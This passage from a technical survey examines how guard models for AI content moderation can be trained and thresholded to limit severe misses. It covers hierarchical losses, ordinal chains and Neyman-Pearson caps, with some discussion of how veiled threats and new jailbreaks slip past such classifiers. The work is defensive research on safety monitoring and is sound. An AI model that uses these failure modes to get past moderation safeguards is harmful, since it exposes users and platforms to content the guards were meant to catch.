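Wang and colleagues don't publish false-alarm or severe-miss rates for SafeAtlas Guard, but their figures are enough to calculate an upper limit on severe misses. The 8B model's mean absolute error on the 5,000 held-out items was 0.326, so its mistakes add up to 1,630 levels. It was off by exactly one level on 1,255 items and by two or more on 170. If all 170 were off by exactly two, the total would be 1,595, so at most 35 could have been off by three or four. A platform that blocked the upper three levels would therefore have allowed at most 35 of the 900 items in the top level, or 3.9%. But that level holds only content that the labelling models had agreed was unsafe, so the limit is weak evidence of how the model handles veiled threats and other severe items that such models tend to overlook.

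## Do nested labels and hierarchical losses reduce severe mistakes?

Nested labels encode severity as a tree of decisions instead of a single ordinal score. A developer can then penalise mistakes on the first decision, whether an item is safe or harmful, more than mistakes about the exact tier. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers disagree about whether tree-based training reduces severe mistakes or only adds mild ones.

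### Trees of topics and trees of severity

Guard developers already use trees, but mostly to organise topics. Wang and colleagues sort the harms in SafeAtlas-VL into 15 categories and 55 subcategories, and keep this tree separate from their five risk levels. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard for text and images whose tree has 8 main branches, 27 categories and more than 80 types of risk.

Distance in a topic tree doesn't measure differences in the size of harms. Advice on shoplifting and advice on murder would presumably both fall under SingGuard's branch for real-world crime, so a loss based on distance in the tree would penalize confusing them only lightly. It would also penalize a false alarm, such as labeling benign content as sexual, the same as confusing cybersecurity with sexual content, because "benign content" is one of SingGuard's eight main branches.

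A severity tree first divides items into safe and harmful, then divides the harmful ones into low, moderate and severe. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 54 with hierarchical labels, 43 of which also begin with a yes-or-no question.

### Hierarchical cross-entropy

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, proposed a loss that follows the branches of a tree. In the severity tree, the probability of "severe" is a product of two decisions:

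P(severe) = P(harmful) × P(severe, given harmful)

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so ordinary cross-entropy is already the loss on the first decision plus the loss on the second. Hierarchical cross-entropy gives each part its own weight:

−w₁ × ln P(harmful) − w₂ × ln P(severe, given harmful)

The table applies this to the severe item from the earlier example, for which model A put 0.50 on "safe" and model B put 0.50 on "moderate".

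| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(harmful) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| P(severe, given harmful) | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Loss on the first decision | 0.693 | 0.051 |
| Loss on the second decision | 0.223 | 0.865 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Total with weights 1 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

With equal weights, the loss is plain cross-entropy and is the same for both models. Halving the weight of the second decision gives model A's mistake the higher loss. Bertinetto and colleagues multiply the weight by e^(−α) at each step down the tree, so halving it corresponds to an α of about 0.69. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

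With weights of 1 and 0.5, the weighted loss equals half the cross-entropy on the four tiers plus half the cross-entropy on safe versus harmful. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) derives this equivalence for trees of any depth. Training a guard jointly on a safe/unsafe task and a severity task, as BingoGuard's developers did, is therefore close to using hierarchical cross-entropy.

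This loss doesn't distort the predicted probabilities as some ordinal losses do. If 80% of the items with certain features are safe and 20% are severe, the best prediction is 0.80 safe and 0.20 severe, because each decision has its own cross-entropy and the weights only change how much each one counts. The weights matter when a model can't get both decisions right and improving one makes the other worse.

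But the tree doesn't capture some differences between tiers. For a severe item, the loss is the same whether the model predicts "low" or "moderate". For a safe item, only the first decision counts, so the loss is the same whether the model predicts "low" or "severe". A platform that blocks only severe content would want training to penalize "severe" more than "low" on safe items, since only a "severe" prediction leads to an over-refusal.

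Bertinetto and colleagues also built soft labels from the tree. Their formula matches the one for ordinal soft labels, except that instead of the number of tiers between two labels, it uses the height of their lowest common ancestor (the first point where their branches meet) divided by the height of the whole tree. In the severity tree, severe and moderate meet at "harmful", halfway up, and severe and safe meet at the top. With β = 5, the targets for a severe item are 0.854 for severe, 0.070 each for moderate and low, and 0.006 for safe.

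### A chain of questions is also an ordinal scale

A deeper tree could have three yes-or-no questions, which are whether an item is low or worse, then, if so, whether it is moderate or worse, and finally whether it is severe. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (Shi, Cao and Raschka, 2021) uses this chain in a method called CORN. The network learns each question after the first only from examples where the previous answer was "yes". It multiplies the three predicted probabilities of "yes" to get the probability that an item is severe.

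Statisticians call a chain of severity questions a sequential or continuation-ratio model. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) shows that the common logistic version meets three formal definitions of an ordinal model. Nested and ordinal encoding therefore overlap, since a chain of severity questions is both.

Multiplying the probabilities also ensures that "severe" is never more probable than "moderate or worse", because no factor can exceed 1. CORAL prevents such contradictions by making its questions share weights. Here each question can have its own weights, so swearing can raise the chance that a text is at least mildly harmful and lower the chance that a harmful text is severe.

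The chain alone doesn't make distant mistakes cost more. For a severe item, CORN's loss is the sum of minus the logarithms of three answers whose product is P(severe), which is ordinary cross-entropy again. Models A and B both score 0.916. If the three questions have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss becomes sensitive to distance:

| Where the model puts 0.50 for a severe item | Simple tree, weights 1 and 0.5 | Chain, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 |
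|---|---|---|
| Safe (model A) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Low | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Moderate (model B) | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The weighted chain separates "low" from "moderate", which the simple tree could not do, but it still treats all false alarms on safe items alike.

Shi and colleagues compared CORN with other methods on guessing ages from photographs and on Fireman, a numerical dataset with 16 ordered categories. The table shows the mean absolute error.

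| Method | MORPH-2 | AFAD | Fireman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.73 | 3.28 | 0.80 |
| Yes-or-no questions with separate weights | 3.13 | 2.85 | **0.76** |
| CORAL | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0.82 |
| CORN | **2.98** | **2.81** | **0.76** |

Since CORN and cross-entropy have the same loss for each item, CORN's advantage must come from something else. It may come from how the network builds its probabilities from separate questions, or from the decision rule. The cross-entropy network picks the most probable class, while CORN counts how many of the "this rank or worse" probabilities exceed 0.5, which suits mean absolute error. Suppose an item has a 0.40 chance of being safe, 0.25 moderate and 0.35 severe. The most probable class is "safe", but CORN's rule gives "moderate" because the item has a 0.60 chance of being moderate or worse. An operator could apply this rule to any guard that returns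 probabilities, without retraining it.

Training each question on the right subset matters. When Shi and colleagues trained every question on all the data but still multiplied the answers, the error rose on three of four datasets. On ratings of how attractive photographs were, for example, it rose from 0.43 to 0.68. The multiplied probabilities also become meaningless. Model A's probabilities for "low or worse", "moderate or worse" and "severe" are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, and multiplying them would give "severe" a probability of 0.09 rather than 0.40.

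*Structured Mixture of Continuation-ratio Logits Models for Ordinal Regression* (2022) also notes that reversing the order of the categories changes a chain model but not a cumulative threshold model. Suppose a developer has 9,000 safe examples, 600 low, 300 moderate and 100 severe. A chain that starts from the safe end trains its last question, moderate or severe, on only 400 examples. A chain that starts with "is it severe?" trains that question on all 10,000, and no earlier verdict can filter out a severe item first. Asking about severe harm first looks safer for a guard, though no experiment seems to have compared the two orders on moderation data.

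### What the first image experiments found

Bertinetto and colleagues tested their two methods on tieredImageNet-H, which arranges 608 object classes in a tree 13 levels high, and iNaturalist-19, which arranges 1,010 species in a biological tree of 8 levels. They measured the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted classes. Confusing two closely related species has a severity of 1, and confusing a plant with an animal has a much higher severity.

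| Training method | Wrong class | Average severity, mistakes only | Average severity, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | |
| Cross-entropy | **31.6%** | 6.97 | **2.20** |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | **6.58** | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| **iNaturalist-19** | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
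| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | **1.03** |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | **2.10** | 1.16 |

On iNaturalist-19, a weak preference for the upper branches (α = 0.1) slightly lowered the severity without adding mistakes. Stronger preferences made the average mistake milder but caused so many more mistakes that the average severity over all images rose.

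The researchers then repeated the training with the classes placed at random in the tree. These networks were far worse at keeping their mistakes within the right branch of their tree, but at some settings they chose the exact class more often than networks trained with the real tree. The first result is probably because classes on the same branch of a real tree look alike, so a network tends to confuse them anyway, while classes on the same branch of a random tree generally don't.

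A severity tree for text falls somewhere between the two. Crude threats of different severity often resemble one another, but a veiled attack plan may look more like a travel question than like other severe items. Even if the loss heavily penalises a "safe" verdict on that plan, the guard cannot detect it unless some feature of the text distinguishes it from a harmless question.

### Did the mistakes get milder, or just more numerous?

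Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, retrained these models and counted the mistakes at each level of severity. The models trained to weight the tree heavily made about as many severe mistakes as those trained with cross-entropy. Their average mistake was less severe largely because they made many additional mild ones.

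The original figures fit this account. On iNaturalist-19, cross-entropy made 44.0 mistakes per 100 images, with a total severity of 107. Soft labels with β = 10 made 55.5 mistakes, with a total severity of about 117. If the extra 11.5 mistakes all had the lowest possible severity, 1, the other 44.0 would have a total severity of about 105, barely below cross-entropy's 107.

A guard's average error could improve in the same misleading way. Suppose the guard makes 10 mistakes that are off by three tiers and 10 that are off by one, for an average of 2 tiers. After retraining, it makes the same 10 three-tier mistakes, but 30 one-tier mistakes instead of 10. The average falls to 1.5, although the severe mistakes haven't changed.

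Karthik and colleagues also found that soft labels badly damaged calibration. On tieredImageNet-H, the calibration error was 1.6% with cross-entropy, 6.3% with hierarchical cross-entropy at α = 0.6, and 59.0% with soft labels at β = 5. Temperature scaling reduced the last two to 3.3% and 10.9%. The damage from soft labels depends a lot on the number of classes. With 608 classes, the tiny targets for the wrong classes add up, leaving the true class a target of at most 20%. With four tiers and the same β, the true class gets 85%, so the problem should be much smaller for a guard developer.

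### Applying the tree at test time

Karthik and colleagues recommend training with plain cross-entropy and using the tree only when choosing an answer. Their method is the expected-cost rule with the tree's heights as costs. In the severity tree, confusing two harmful tiers costs 1 and confusing safe with harmful costs 2. For model A's item, the expected costs are:

- safe: 2 × 0.50 = 1.00
- severe: 2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.10 = 1.10
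- low or moderate: 2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.45 = 1.45

The answer is still "safe". Karthik and colleagues prove that, for any tree, this rule never overturns a class with a probability above 0.5. Switching from that class to another adds the height of their lowest common ancestor to the error when the first class was right, and subtracts at most that height when it was wrong. If the first class is right more than half the time, switching can't reduce the expected error.

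This is reassuring for object recognition, because the rule barely affects accuracy, but it is a serious limitation for moderation. An item with a 51% chance of being safe and a 49% chance of being severe would always pass, whereas the cost matrix in the earlier example justified blocking at 3.8%. Tree heights, like ordinal distances, are also the same whether a severe item is labelled safe or a safe item is labelled severe. An operator can therefore keep the rule but should replace the heights with real misclassification costs.

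In the image tests, the method mainly improved the ranking of the alternatives. When Garg and colleagues reran it on iNaturalist-19, the average tree distance of the five highest-ranked classes fell from 1.97 to 1.32, while the average severity of the actual mistakes fell only from 2.39 to 2.33. This would help a search engine that shows five results, but a guard acts on a single verdict. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) extends the approach by deriving the best decision rule for each of several measures, including rules that can return a branch of the tree instead of a single class.

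### Hierarchy-aware features

Garg and colleagues replied that a correction at test time does not train the network to use the tree. They trained a separate classifier for each level of the tree, all using the same internal features. The finest classifier learns from the true labels. Each coarser classifier learns to match the sum of the finer one's probabilities, so its probability for "dog" should equal the total for all the breeds. Two further loss terms push apart images from different branches and align each group's parameters with those of its members.

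On CIFAR-100, this left the number of mistakes at 2,227 and reduced their total severity by 4.8%. On iNaturalist-19, the number of mistakes rose by 13 to 14,859, but their total severity fell by 4.9%. On tieredImageNet-H, both were almost unchanged. Garg and colleagues argue for reporting the number of mistakes alongside their total severity. The average severity per mistake falls when a model adds mild mistakes, and the average over all images falls mostly when it makes fewer mistakes. *Hier-COS* (2025) adds that severity scores are hard to compare between label trees.

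Garg and colleagues also report how often each method picks the right top-level group. These figures are the most relevant to severe misses, because the top-level choice in a severity tree is between safe and harmful. The table shows the percentage of images each method put in the wrong class and, after the slash, in the wrong top-level group.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist-19 | tieredImageNet-H |
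|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.3 / 2.88 | 36.4 / 2.48 | 30.6 / 1.93 |
| Cross-entropy with tree costs at test time | 22.2 / 2.73 | 36.5 / 2.38 | 30.7 / 1.79 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.6 | 30.4 / 3.53 | 45.5 / 2.19 | 34.5 / **1.68** |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 32.2 / 3.81 | 74.7 / 2.11 | 39.0 / 1.99 |
| Hierarchy-aware features | 22.3 / **2.29** | 36.4 / **2.01** | 30.5 / 1.89 |

The 2021 critique is slightly overstated. On two of the datasets, hierarchical cross-entropy produced 12% to 13% fewer of the worst mistakes than plain cross-entropy, but many more mild ones. It did worse on CIFAR-100, where its overall accuracy was much lower. Hierarchy-aware features reduced the worst mistakes by about a fifth on CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19 without that loss of accuracy.

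More recent results are more favourable. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) combines two ideas from the earlier losses, summing probabilities within each group and smoothing the labels, and improved accuracy over cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and image dataset. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reduced severe mistakes on four of five datasets by describing the label tree in text prompts. On text, Schuurmans and Frăsincar (2023) found in *Global Hierarchical Neural Networks using Hierarchical Softmax* that a network with one decision per branch had a higher macro F1 than a flat one on all four datasets.

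In most of these image tests, though, the top-level decision is easy, and cross-entropy alone gets it right at least 97% of the time in the table above. Moderation may be more like the skin-lesion data in *H²EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026), where the first decision is the hard part. Choosing the wrong one of four broad lesion groups accounts for 70% to 74% of all mistakes there, and supplying the correct group raises accuracy on the 40 final classes from about 57% to 79%. With ordinary probabilities, a tree of classifiers did no better on this data than a flat one, with accuracy averaged over classes of 32.0% compared with 32.9%.

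Liu and Zhuang's own model also estimates how much evidence there is for each decision in the tree. It was about as accurate as the others on the final classes, but its wrong predictions fell in the right broad group 19% more often than those of cross-entropy models.

### Backing off to a coarser label

A classifier that is unsure of the exact class can give a broader one. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan on which a model assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumours. A system that answers only when one class passes a threshold would reject the scan, but one that can use the label hierarchy would add the three probabilities and report a malignant tumour with 99% confidence.

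Their "climbing" rule starts at the most probable class and moves up the tree until the total probability of the current branch reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, model B's item starts at "moderate" (0.50) and stops at "harmful" (0.95). In the deeper chain it would stop at "moderate or worse" (0.90), which is more useful to a platform that blocks from moderate up. Model A's item starts at "safe" (0.50) and climbs to the top, so the system gives no verdict. Both items can then go to a reviewer, including the severe one that model A would have allowed.

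Across 1,115 image classifiers, climbing to a broader label when uncertain improved the trade-off between avoiding mistakes and giving specific answers by an average of 15% over rejecting uncertain images. An older rule, which picks the most specific label above the threshold from anywhere in the tree, improved the trade-off by 7%.

Climbing can fail when the probability of harm is split across several tiers. Suppose an item has a 0.40 chance of being safe and a 0.20 chance of belonging to each of the three harmful tiers. The rule starts at "safe", and with a threshold of 0.35 it stays there, even though the item is 60% likely to be harmful. A flat guard that reports its most probable tier makes the same mistake. A nested guard that first decides between safe and harmful would get it right, as would a flat guard if the operator added up its three harmful probabilities before deciding.

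The measure of an answer's specificity also needs adjusting for moderation. Goren and colleagues score an answer by how many final classes it rules out. In the severity tree, "harmful" rules out only one of four classes and scores 0.21, although for most platforms it is the more important part of the verdict. They can also set the threshold to meet a chosen accuracy, but that target covers all items together. A guard could meet a 95% target on ordinary traffic and still miss every severe item, because severe items are rare.

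### What a first-stage verdict hides

If a guard first classifies content as safe or harmful and then grades the severity of only the harmful content, the second stage cannot recover severe items that the first stage passed as safe. Suppose the first stage misses 10 of 100 severe items and the second correctly grades 85 of the other 90. A platform that blocks only severe content would miss 15 items, and a perfect second stage would recover only 5 of them.

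Multiplying the probabilities from the two stages, instead of making a hard decision at each one, can catch severe items that the first stage would have allowed. If the first stage gives an item a 10% chance of being harmful and the second gives it an 80% chance of being severe if harmful, its chance of being severe is 8%. An operator who blocks anything with more than a 3.8% chance of being severe would block this item, even though the first stage would have judged it safe. However, the second stage must then run on every item, including safe ones unlike anything in its training data, and its estimates for those may be unreliable.

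Lowering the first stage's threshold is simpler but can increase over-refusals. A second stage trained only on harmful items cannot answer "safe", so it assigns every false alarm to a harmful tier, and a strict platform then blocks them all. Adding "safe" as a fourth answer would let the second stage correct the first stage's false alarms.

Nested training makes good use of incomplete labels. Most moderation data is labelled only safe or unsafe, and Liu and Zhuang point out that an item with only a coarse label can still train the decisions above that point in the tree. A flat model can also learn from such an item if the developer applies the loss to the sum of the three harmful probabilities, although Liu and Zhuang say it would have to discard the item or invent a finer label.

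### Flat and nested hate-speech classifiers compared

There seems to be no published comparison of flat and nested training for modern guard models. The closest evidence is a study of hate speech by Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024), in *HierSentNet*. They sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neither, using 24,783 tweets (the Davidson dataset) and 19,229 posts from Twitter and Gab (HateXplain), and compared three designs:

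- a flat classifier that chooses among the three classes
- a severity tree that first separates abusive posts from the rest, then hateful from offensive ones
- a tree that first separates offensive posts, the largest class among the tweets, from everything else, then hateful posts from harmless ones

Each tree ran once with hard decisions and once with the probabilities multiplied. The table shows the results for logistic regression, with rare classes weighted more heavily in training. The last column gives the F1 score for the hateful class.

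| Design | Tweets: macro F1 | Hateful tweets recognised | Offensive tweets called hateful | HateXplain: macro F1 | HateXplain: hate F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 74.5 | **48.5%** | 5.0% | **66.2** | 73.7 |
| Severity tree, hard decisions | **74.6** | 46.7% | 5.1% | 64.9 | 72.7 |
| Severity tree, probabilities | 74.0 | 44.1% | 4.8% | 66.1 | **75.2** |
| Largest class first, hard decisions | 73.5 | **48.5%** | 5.3% | 64.8 | 71.4 |
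| Largest class first, probabilities | 73.7 | 45.5% | **4.6%** | 63.8 | 71.0 |

The severity tree performed about as well as the flat classifier overall but recognised slightly fewer hateful tweets. Multiplying the probabilities improved the tree's performance on HateXplain but not on the tweets.

The tree that separated the largest class first did worse overall because it put hateful and harmless posts on the same branch. Its second stage was trained without offensive tweets, so any that reached it by mistake were labelled either hateful or harmless. The number of harmless tweets labelled hateful rose from 23 to 48. Using probabilities barely helped, which suggests that the grouping itself caused the problem. As in the random-tree experiment, grouping unlike classes can make results worse.

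A third dataset, OLID, suited nested training better because its annotators had decided in sequence whether a tweet was offensive, whether it had a target, and what kind of target it was. A label tree matching this sequence raised macro F1 from 72.8 to 74.2 on the first decision, where a severe miss would begin, but did slightly worse on the later ones, so the overall score didn't change.

Weighting the rare classes had a much larger effect than any label tree. For the flat classifier, it raised the share of hateful tweets recognised from 26.6% to 48.5%, but also raised the share of offensive tweets called hateful from 1.5% to 5.0%. Adjusting the scores after training worked equally well and left the probabilities unchanged.

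Alve and colleagues used simple word-based models and a small neural network. With the neural network, both trees also did slightly worse than the flat design. The study did not test pretrained language models, so the results might differ for a modern guard model.

Their results do support backing off to a coarser label. About 40% of the hateful tweets were classified as offensive and only about 12% as neither. In HateXplain, the flat classifier labelled 57% of the hateful posts about gay people as hateful and 89% as either hateful or offensive. For hateful posts about refugees, the figures were 55% and 76%. A system that could label posts "abusive, tier unclear" would let a reviewer see many of the posts it now grades too low. It would have to send only the posts whose tier is in doubt, because 83% of the tweets in the Davidson dataset are hateful or offensive, too many to review. It would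 still miss the hateful posts that it labels harmless.

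## Can a classifier guarantee few severe misses?

An operator can limit the worst kind of mistake instead of weighting every kind, as a cost matrix does. For example, the operator might require that the guard rate at most 5% of severe items too low while making as few other mistakes as possible. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. The original version handles two classes, such as sick and healthy. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends it to ordered classes.

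Their hierarchical version sets a separate cap, α, for every tier except the mildest:

P(predicted tier is less severe than i, given that the true tier is i) ≤ α_i

A four-tier scale has three caps, one each for severe, moderate and low items. Within those caps, the method minimises the remaining errors, which are all items rated too severe. On a moderation platform, these errors cause over-refusals.

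No finite set of examples can guarantee that a guard meets its cap, α, so the user also sets δ, the permitted chance of exceeding it. Suppose α and δ are both 0.05. If many developers followed the procedure, each with their own examples, at most 5% of them would end up with a guard that rates more than 5% of severe items too low.

### How the algorithm sets its thresholds

The method works with any classifier that gives a probability for each tier.

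1. The developer trains the classifier on part of the data and holds out the rest.
2. Each tier except the mildest gets a score. For severe it is P(severe), for moderate P(moderate) / (P(low) + P(safe)), and for low P(low) / P(safe).
3. The developer sets the severe threshold low enough that nearly all the held-out severe examples score above it.
4. The developer then sets the moderate threshold using held-out moderate examples, and after that the low threshold.
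5. Lowering an earlier threshold never breaks its cap, so the algorithm also tries lower values. It keeps the combination that rates the fewest items too severe on a further held-out set.

The classifier applies the same sequence to a new item. If the item's first score reaches the severe threshold, the classifier labels it severe. Otherwise, it checks the moderate threshold, and so on. This is the chain of questions from the last section, starting at the severe end.

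The thresholds depend on one another because a moderate item labelled severe has not been rated too low. Suppose 40% of moderate items already end up in the severe tier. If at most 5% of all moderate items may be rated too low, that permits errors on 8.3% of the other 60%. The algorithm adds a safety margin for the uncertainty in that 60%, which lowers the permitted share to 6.9% with 250 held-out examples. In simulations with three classes and logistic regression, accounting for this dependence cut the share of the mildest class placed in the middle one from 8.2% to 4.6%, with both caps still met.

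### How many severe examples it takes

Imagine the score below which exactly 5% of all severe items fall. If the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among n held-out severe examples, the guard exceeds its cap only if all n examples scored above that point. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the chance is 0.95^n. In general, the smallest sample must satisfy

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

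For a 5% cap with 95% confidence, the formula gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 severe examples, the same number Wang and colleagues give. A 1% cap with the same confidence requires 299.

At these minimum sizes, the threshold has to sit at the lowest-scoring severe example, so one odd or mislabelled item can decide it. A larger sample lets the developer place the threshold above a few examples. If k − 1 of them may fall below it, the condition becomes

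the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j) ≤ δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. One example may fall below the threshold once there are 93 examples for a 5% cap, or 473 for a 1% cap. With 250 examples and a 5% cap, six may fall below it, or 2.4%.

The gap between 2.4% and 5% is a safety margin that makes the classifier unlikely to exceed the cap. A developer who picks the threshold that misses 5% of the held-out examples will exceed the cap about half the time. In the simulations, this simpler method had a true error rate of up to 7.4% in 95% of runs, compared with 4.5% for the hierarchical method. Choosing a classifier by its performance on the training data has a similar problem. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) shows that such classifiers miss the required accuracy on average because their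 performance on the training data overstates their true accuracy.

Unlike the expected-cost rule, the guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. The thresholds depend only on how the classifier ranks the held-out examples, so an overconfident classifier can still meet its cap. The guarantee does require that the classifier wasn't trained on the held-out examples and that future items come from the same source.

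Wang and colleagues also compared their method with class weights, in a simulation where the mildest class was twice as common as each of the others. They searched for weights that gave about the same overall error as a 10% cap. Logistic regression needed weights of 80:50:1 and still rated 13.5% of the top class too low, compared with 7.5% under the cap. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) needed weights of 15:10:1, so weights that suit one model can't simply be reused for another.

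In a separate simulation, several ordinal models rated between 10% and 40% of cases in the top two classes too low. Those models had not been set up to favour the severe end of the scale, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against ordinal encoding. A developer could train a guard with an ordinal loss and then set its thresholds by the hierarchical method.

### The COVID-19 study

Wang and colleagues combined 20 public datasets covering 864 people: 318 with severe or critical COVID-19, 353 with mild or moderate disease and 193 healthy. For each person, they had measurements of gene activity in 18 types of blood cell. They condensed these in four ways, added the person's age, and trained three standard classifiers on each version. Both caps were 20%, with a 20% chance of exceeding them. They averaged each result over 50 random splits of the data.

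Without caps, the classifiers rated between 23% and 47% of severe patients too low. Adding caps lowered this to between 16% and 18% for all 12 combinations. The table shows error rates, in per cent, before and after adding caps. "Best" and "weakest" refer to the methods for condensing the gene data.

| Classifier | Severe rated too low | Moderate rated healthy | Moderate rated severe | Healthy rated ill | All errors |
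|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best | 24.1 → 16.9 | 10.8 → 13.1 | 21.6 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 20.2 | 26.7 → 28.5 |
| Random forest, best | 30.0 → 16.2 | 3.6 → 12.0 | 21.9 → 40.7 | 48.3 → 29.0 | 32.3 → 34.0 |
| Logistic regression, weakest | 46.6 → 17.2 | 15.3 → 9.1 | 28.0 → 64.0 | 63.7 → 80.2 | 49.1 → 54.2 |
| Neural network | 40.3 → 16.4 | 15.3 → 8.7 | 37.0 → 66.6 | 70.8 → 82.4 | 52.0 → 55.2 |

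The overall error rose by only a few points, but this understates the effect on moderate patients, many more of whom were now rated severe. On a platform that blocks only severe content, the same change would greatly increase over-refusals.

Healthy people did better with the random forest. It had rated only 3.6% of moderate patients healthy, well under the 20% cap, so the algorithm could relax that threshold and call more people healthy. In the last two rows, the classifier can barely tell the groups apart, and it stays within the cap only by rating four out of five healthy people as ill.

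A 20% cap is also loose by moderation standards. The about 111 severe patients available for setting the threshold were enough for a 5% cap with 95% confidence, but that cap would have placed even more people in the severe group.

### The 2026 software and a rarer class

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned the method into *HNPclassifier*, a package for the statistics language R. It accepts a trained model or a table of scores, so a developer could use an existing guard's probabilities without retraining it. They also tested the method on more than three classes. With five simulated classes, a random forest and 10% caps, the share of the top class rated too low fell from 42.5% to 6.5%, while overall error rose from 47.4% to 52.7%.

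Their diabetes example is closer to moderation because the class that matters most is rare. In a survey of 253,680 Americans, 1.8% had pre-diabetes, 13.9% had diabetes and the rest had neither. Yang and colleagues put pre-diabetes first because prevention can still work at that stage, so they ordered the classes by priority, not severity. They trained on 5% of the data and allowed errors on 40% of people with pre-diabetes.

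Ordinary logistic regression missed every case of pre-diabetes, but its overall error was only 15.4%. With the caps, it missed 35.7% of these cases and its overall error rose to 44.8%. These figures imply that it flagged between 36% and 50% of people with neither condition. A support vector machine met the same caps by flagging at least three-quarters of the people with neither condition.

### Would it work for moderation?

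No one seems to have published a test of hierarchical Neyman-Pearson classification on a guard model. The first difficulty would be finding enough severe examples. Capping the rate of severe misses at 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 of them, and a 1% cap takes at least 299. If 20 of every 10,000 requests are severe, a developer would have to grade about 29,500 random requests to find 59 severe ones and 149,500 to find 299. BingoGuard's test set has 259 responses at its top level and FlexBench has 250 prompts, enough for the 5% cap but not for the 1% cap. Synthetic examples are easier to get, but the guarantee then covers only synthetic text.

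A single cap on the miss rate for all severe content can also hide a complete failure on one kind of harm. If 4% of severe items concern biological weapons, a classifier could miss every one of them and still meet a 5% cap. Testing a separate 1% cap for each of Microsoft's four harm categories would take 1,196 severe examples in total.

Label errors also affect the guarantee. Veiled threats that annotators didn't recognise never enter the held-out set, so the cap doesn't cover them. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) adapts the approach to noisy labels, but without the hierarchical ordering.

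Attackers are a harder problem because they change the severe items. According to *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing and spam filters, the error rate can rise from α to at most α + ε if the distribution of future items differs from that of the held-out items by at most ε (in total variation distance). Suppose a new jailbreak accounts for a tenth of severe prompts and always gets past the guard. A guard that misses 5% of the rest now misses 14.5% overall, close to the limit of 15%. A cap on false alarms is safer against such attacks, because attackers who disguise harmful items don't change the harmless ones.

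A cap also doesn't reflect how rare severe items are. In the example with 20 severe requests in 10,000, lowering the severe miss rate from 10% to 5% catches one more severe request. If this raises the over-refusal rate from 2% to 10%, the platform blocks about 800 more safe requests. With the earlier costs of 50 for a severe miss and 2 for an over-refusal, the change saves 50 but adds about 1,600.

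Existing guards could have to block many more safe items to meet a cap on misses. Hu found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, Google's guard, missed 50.2%, so limiting misses to 5% of all harmful items would mean moving their thresholds a long way. Guards whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1 might have no usable threshold. If more than 5% of severe items score exactly 0, along with most safe ones, a guard can meet the cap only by blocking everything.

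### Guarantees already applied to guards

Related guarantees for guard models appeared in 2026, mostly based on conformal methods, which also set thresholds from held-out examples. Bista and colleagues cap false alarms. For each email they calculate

p = (1 + number of held-out legitimate emails scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

and act when p is at or below the permitted rate. Smaller values of p trigger stronger actions, from review by an analyst to automatic blocking. With a 1% cap, Claude Sonnet 4's false-alarm rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, while the share of harmful emails it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, largely because it used only ten different scores and the threshold had to jump from one to the next. A fine-tuned BERT model, with 1,176 different scores, still caught 99.5%.

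This kind of guarantee holds on average over possible held-out samples, which is weaker than the guarantee that Wang and colleagues offer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set out both versions. For control on average, the threshold must satisfy

(number of held-out errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

so 19 examples are enough for a 5% cap and 99 for a 1% cap. But with samples that small, the true error rate exceeds the cap about 37% of the time. *CORA* (2026) uses the average version to limit harmful actions by an agent that operates a phone. For severe misses, where one bad threshold may stay in use for months, the stronger version seems worth the extra examples.

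Even the stronger version can fail in a particular case. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a system that answers quickly only when it is confident enough. With a target error rate of 10%, one model's actual rate was 10.5%. A 1% target requires about 300 groups of decisions without an error, and three other models were never allowed to answer quickly under it.

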